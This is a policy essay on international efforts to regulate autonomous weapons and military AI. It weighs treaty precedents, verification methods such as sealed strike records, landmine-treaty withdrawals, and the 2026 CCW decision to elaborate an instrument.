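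The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is about as favourable a test as Brekelmans's argument could have. It is binding and clear, has 193 members including Russia, and has its own inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The convention allows police to use CS, a riot-control gas, but forbids it as a method of warfare. The OPCW found CS in samples that Ukraine had collected near the front, though it did not determine who had used it.

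Other countries have penalised Russia over chemical weapons. After the former spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, more than 20 countries expelled over 100 Russian diplomats. In November 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to the OPCW's executive council for the first time. Britain and the European Union have also imposed sanctions over chemical weapons in Ukraine. But the Dutch and German intelligence services concluded that Russia was using them more often, so the penalties were not enough to stop it.

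In Syria, confrontation achieved more because the United States backed it with a threat of force. After a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, the Syrian government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals to avoid American air strikes. Even so, it kept enough sarin, or the means to make it, for another attack in April 2017. Other countries are unlikely to make a similar threat against Russia over the software in its drones.

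A much older rule looks more like a requirement for human approval of drone strikes. Under a 1936 protocol that Germany accepted, a submarine generally had to bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. To do so, the submarine had to surface, which took away its main protection. Germany abandoned the rule early in the Second World War, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. At Nuremberg, the judges found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rule, but they did not base his sentence on that breach because the British and Americans had done much the same.

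To confront Russia over autonomous weapons, the Dutch would therefore need allies who follow the rule themselves. If American or Ukrainian drones also choose their own targets, Russia can easily reply by pointing to them. This makes confrontation harder to combine with conditional promises, because a state that responds to a breach by breaking the rule itself loses much of its standing to complain.

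A norm can also make weapons harder to obtain by influencing the companies that make them. In 2016 Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, stopped producing them, although the United States had never joined the treaty against them. Textron said the political climate had made sales hard to approve. At the A Coruña summit, the UN's disarmament research institute and its human rights office launched voluntary guidelines for companies that make military AI, with Microsoft and Hitachi America among the collaborators (UNIDIR, 2026). Such guidelines might influence a company that wants to sell to both armies and civilians. They will hardly influence a Russian drone factory, although many of its processors come from companies they could influence.

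None of these precedents involved rules as weak as REAIM's. Suppose the Netherlands had used the Pathways to Action to confront Russia over the seven V2Us that reportedly attacked a group of vehicles and civilians. Russia had not endorsed the text, and even a signatory could have replied that paragraph 12 calls only for human involvement "appropriate" to the context, and that having a person choose the area met that standard. The older ban on indiscriminate attacks, which Russia has accepted, would have supported a much firmer accusation. Principles can help with that accusation, though more slowly and modestly than Brekelmans described, by showing what careful armies do, so that a court or another government can judge whether an attacker took proper precautions.

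### Why autonomy is hard to inspect

The Chemical Weapons Convention worked best for things that inspectors could weigh. By July 2023, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, totalling more than 72,000 tonnes. RSIS points out that military AI, by contrast, is not a physical weapon that can be counted like a missile.

Two drones with the same airframe, camera and processor may differ only in a single setting that determines whether the drone waits for a pilot to confirm the target. An inspector who examined a drone that waits could not tell whether next week's update would remove that step. The program that recognises a tank can also guide a drone to a target that a person has already chosen, so banning the program would ban much of the terminal guidance that leaves the choice of target to a human.

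Inspectors could ask to read the software, but an army has good reasons to refuse. A rival that knows how a drone recognises a tank can work out how to disguise one. RSIS also notes that states have no incentive to open their military data to outsiders. Even with access, inspectors would learn little from the code, because a neural network consists of millions of numbers, and nobody can simply read them to find out what it will attack.

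Verification can be possible even when a technology has both civilian and military uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers any toxic chemical unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, and inspectors can check whether the type and quantity fit that purpose. For example, a pesticide factory has no need for a tonne of sarin. Inspectors cannot use quantity to check software in the same way, because an army with one copy can install it on a million drones.

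The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union joined it while employing tens of thousands of people in a secret weapons programme. Anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Without inspections, a binding treaty on autonomous weapons could fail in the same way, leaving compliant members unaware that others were cheating.

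### What inspectors could check

Proposals for verification therefore concentrate on how an army tests and uses its weapons. An army could demonstrate a drone at a test range, let foreign observers jam the link, and show that the drone breaks off its attack. The demonstration would prove only what that version of the drone did that day. Software can also be designed to defeat such a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected when they were on a test stand and cut their emissions, and about 11 million cars had the software by the time regulators exposed it in 2015. Researchers had caught the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, but the equivalent check on a drone would mean observing it in battle.

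Records offer more. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep a sealed record of each attack, including what the operator saw and ordered. Simplified, it could work like this:

1. The drone system records the video, the operator's command and the time.
2. The army computes a short code from the file. Any later change to the file would produce a different code.
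3. It sends only the code to an international body, so the record itself stays secret.
4. After an incident, or for a random check, the body asks to see a particular record and compares it with the code.

Inspectors can sometimes deter cheating by checking only a few attack records. If 5 per cent of an army's attacks lacked a human decision and the records were honest, checking six records at random would give a 26 per cent chance of finding at least one such attack. That is just above the 25 per cent needed to deter cheating in one of the repeated games worked out earlier. Checking 50 would raise the chance to 92 per cent. If only 1 per cent of attacks broke the rule, inspectors would need to check 29 records to reach 25 per cent.

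An army that wanted to cheat would leave those attacks out of the records. Inspectors would have to check the records against evidence the army does not control, such as wreckage, serial numbers or the other side's videos. An army at war will also hesitate to tell an international body how many attacks it has made, even in code. The proposal suits investigations after a suspicious attack better than routine inspection.

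An army should want most of what such investigations need for its own purposes too. REAIM's Pathways to Action recommends audit trails, digital forensics and tying each system to the uses for which it passed its tests, but leaves all of this to individual countries. If the signatories also agreed on a common format for the records and on how long to keep them, a later treaty could use the same records. The American military cannot tell whether AI played a part in particular strikes, which suggests that some armies are far from having such records.

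If states declared how they use their weapons, outsiders could compare those declarations with the evidence. A state could declare that a drone attacks only vehicles, only within a set area, and only after a person has chosen the target. If several wrecks then turned up with no means of communication, other states could at least ask how a person had chosen targets that moved after launch. Ukraine has found V2U drones without modems, which is evidence of this sort, and obtaining it required no access to Russian code. Such wrecks are not conclusive on their own, because many cruise missiles also have no communication link and fly to targets that people chose beforehand.

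A rule about hardware would be easier to check than one about human control. States could require every drone that hunts for targets to carry a working link to an operator, and anyone who recovered a wreck could check whether it had one. The rule would be crude, because it would not prove that an operator was watching, and jamming could still cut the link. But it would be harder to evade than a rule requiring "appropriate" control.

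### The landmine treaty and Russia's neighbours

Even if compliance can be checked, a treaty can lose members when a rival never joins it. After talks that required consensus failed to ban anti-personnel landmines, a group of states negotiated a treaty against them separately in 1997. More than 160 states joined and destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines, but Russia, China and the United States stayed out.

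Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, on 27 December 2025. Finland left on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. The defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states had jointly recommended withdrawal in March 2025. They argued that the threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown considerably, and that their forces needed flexibility and freedom of choice. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, pointed out that Russia was not a member and used mines ruthlessly. Ukraine, which cannot complete a withdrawal while it is at war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

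These governments had accepted a limit that Russia never accepted, and when they came to fear an invasion, they saw the limit as too great a burden. They did not complain of hidden cheating. Brekelmans described this situation, which supports his reluctance to accept burdensome rules that bind only one side. It also suggests that a treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia could work well for decades and then lose the members most exposed to attack.

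Norway complicates this, because it also borders Russia but stayed in the landmine treaty. Its land border with Russia is much shorter than Finland's, which may have made mines seem less necessary. Finland endorsed the Pathways to Action within months of leaving the treaty, so a government can drop a demanding limit and still support less demanding ones.

The mine treaty requires six months' notice, so Russia and everyone else knew the withdrawals were coming. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after it joined in 2012 and had to rebuild its stock. A state that left a treaty on autonomous weapons might only need to install a software update, which it could prepare before giving notice. An exit clause would therefore protect the remaining members less than it does for mines, though it would remove much of the risk of joining for a state that later left.

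### What Biden and Xi promised

Two rivals can also make a promise without a treaty. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed no formal agreement, but RSIS thought their public statement still carried weight. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment on their own in 2022.

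China stayed out of the Seoul text, mainly because of the wording on human involvement in nuclear decisions. Two months later, Xi agreed with Biden on a single sentence expressing a similar idea. China evidently found it easier to accept a short statement between two leaders, with no obligations about how to run a nuclear command, than a paragraph in a document that other countries had drafted.

The statement did not lead either power to support a wider rule, and neither voted for the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command. No one could check the promise either, since neither country will show the other how its nuclear command works. The promise is still useful because neither leader has much reason to break it. Similar statements could work for other decisions that no leader wants to leave to software. They would be weak protection against drones that choose their own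 targets, because armies have a reason to use those.

Bessent's account of the Trump–Xi agreement in November 2026 suggests that the idea lasted beyond Biden's presidency and now covers more than nuclear weapons. That is encouraging, though a promise about "major military actions" is harder to interpret than one about nuclear launch.

### The text that the expert group agreed

The main attempt at a treaty falls under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement with 128 members, to which states can add protocols on particular weapons. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons from 2024 to 2026. On 28 January, the day Brekelmans faced the committee in The Hague, in den Bosch was explaining changes in the draft to outside observers, according to *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*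 (Acheson, 2026).

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Tom Berendsen, the Dutch foreign minister, announced the result the next day, as AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. In den Bosch presented the report to CCW members the following week. An automatic transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, shows what the group agreed and what it left out.

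The text characterises lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that the laws of war apply to them, and requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with those laws. It also covers ways to reduce risks over a weapon's life and who is responsible for its use. Italy's delegate explained that people may exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly", so an army could count programming a target list as control.

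Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Panama regretted the lack of any discussion of ethics or guidance on how to apply human control in practice. France listed technical gaps, including legal reviews of modified systems and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission settings. The American delegate also wanted more work on when states should review a modified system.

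That gap is serious because an update can change what a weapon can do. Suppose lawyers approve a drone that attacks only targets a pilot has marked, and an update then lets it find a new target if it loses the old one. The original approval means little if that update needs no review, but an army that updates its drones every three weeks will ignore a rule that requires a full review each time. A workable rule would probably require a new review only when an update changes what the weapon may attack, where it may attack, or what a person must approve.

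Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations, according to another United Nations transcript. That limits the text's use in court. It is still more useful politically than anything REAIM has produced, because the United States, Russia and China all let it pass. Russia's delegate told the September meeting that human control was important for ensuring compliance with the law, though he insisted that each state should decide how to exercise it. If investigators can show that a Russian weapon attacked people without human control, other governments can now quote Russia's own position.

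### The decision of 21 November

Separate UN talks in Geneva in June covered military AI as a whole, but they were an informal exchange rather than a negotiation. RSIS had hoped they would revive some of the momentum lost during the delay before the A Coruña summit. They were never likely to produce rules, because the United States was absent and Russia opposed binding measures, so the CCW conference in November mattered more.

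Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. In October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that 163 states then voted in a General Assembly committee to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against.

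That majority could not decide the matter, because the CCW works by consensus and any member can block a decision. The CCW has not produced a new protocol since 2003.

Russia held up the first day in November by objecting to the agenda. The United States proposed spending five years on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Negotiators reached a compromise at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The expert group is to "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries had refused to accept the word "negotiate".

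JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the group of states will draft the substance of an agreement before recommending either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The United States prefers voluntary norms. Russia maintains that existing law governs autonomous weapons, but most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to one.

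Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it optimistically or pessimistically, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Campaigners called the mandate watered down, which is understandable, since UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to start in 2026.

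The United States moved from supporting five years of work on guidelines to accepting two years of work on an instrument that might be binding. But it gave up little, because it can still block a protocol in 2028. The same is true of Russia. The decision is therefore weak evidence that either country has changed its mind. A proposal from one of them for a specific prohibition, or agreement to fill the gap on modified systems, would be better evidence.

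States may discuss more frankly which weapons to forbid if they postpone deciding whether the agreement will be legally binding. But cautious governments will probably negotiate every sentence as if it were going to be binding, and if the text turns out to be voluntary, ambitious governments will have weakened it for nothing.

Making an agreement legally binding would achieve less than the debate over it suggests. CCW members choose which protocols to join, so Russia could allow a binding protocol to be adopted and then not join it. A protocol also needs a way to investigate breaches, and the CCW has no inspectorate. For Brekelmans's purpose, a voluntary text that Russia had accepted, with common rules on records, might be more useful than a binding one that Russia had not joined and nobody could check.

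Governments that lose patience could leave the consensus forum, as they did over landmines and later cluster bombs, and would get a stricter text sooner. At the September meeting, South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned against moving the subject elsewhere, and South Korea stressed the need to include all major states. Brekelmans had made the same objection in parliament.

Waiting also has a disadvantage, because the technology changes quickly. If a drone's software is out of date after three weeks, as Tuinman said, it will go through about 35 versions before the end of 2028. A text that describes particular technologies would be obsolete before it was adopted. In den Bosch told the September meeting that the group had tried to write a characterisation that would last. Rules about what a weapon does and what a person decides have the best chance of lasting.

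### REAIM after A Coruña

REAIM will hold at least one more summit, which Boswijk announced for Kenya in 2027. Kenya hosted REAIM's African consultations in 2024 and 2025, and its defence minister, Soipan Tuya, met UNIDIR's director at A Coruña to discuss further cooperation. The director told the summit that REAIM was at an inflection point. UNIDIR now wants its work to fit with the growing UN talks.

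The Global Commission's report, *Responsible by Design*, offers one agenda. The states at A Coruña only took note of it, although HCSS (2026), which runs the commission's secretariat, presented this as proof that the report had contributed directly to policy. The states left out three of its core proposals: a binding agreement on nuclear weapons, a permanent forum and an expert network. RSIS attributed the first omission to nuclear powers' unwillingness to accept conditions on their arsenals, and the other two to the cost of running new bodies.

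A prisoner's dilemma does not explain why states passed over the forum and the network. Neither would require a state to give up any weapons, and no state would lose a battle because its experts had talked to another state's experts. Governments that invest billions in military AI could afford both. Because China and the United States did not sign in A Coruña, a permanent forum might begin as a group of middle powers, but it would give them somewhere to compare test methods and incident reports between summits.

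RSIS suggested that the next summit focus on putting safeguards into practice rather than on outcome documents. A year earlier, after the Seoul summit, it had argued that REAIM needed funded working groups. The Kenyan hosts could begin by asking the 45 signatories of the Pathways to Action to publish what they have done to implement it. Each government could report whether it has named a responsible official, trains operators before a system enters use, and keeps audit trails. These are factual questions, and a government can largely answer them without revealing how its weapons work. If most of the 45 could not answer, the principles would have failed for reasons other than Russian non-compliance.
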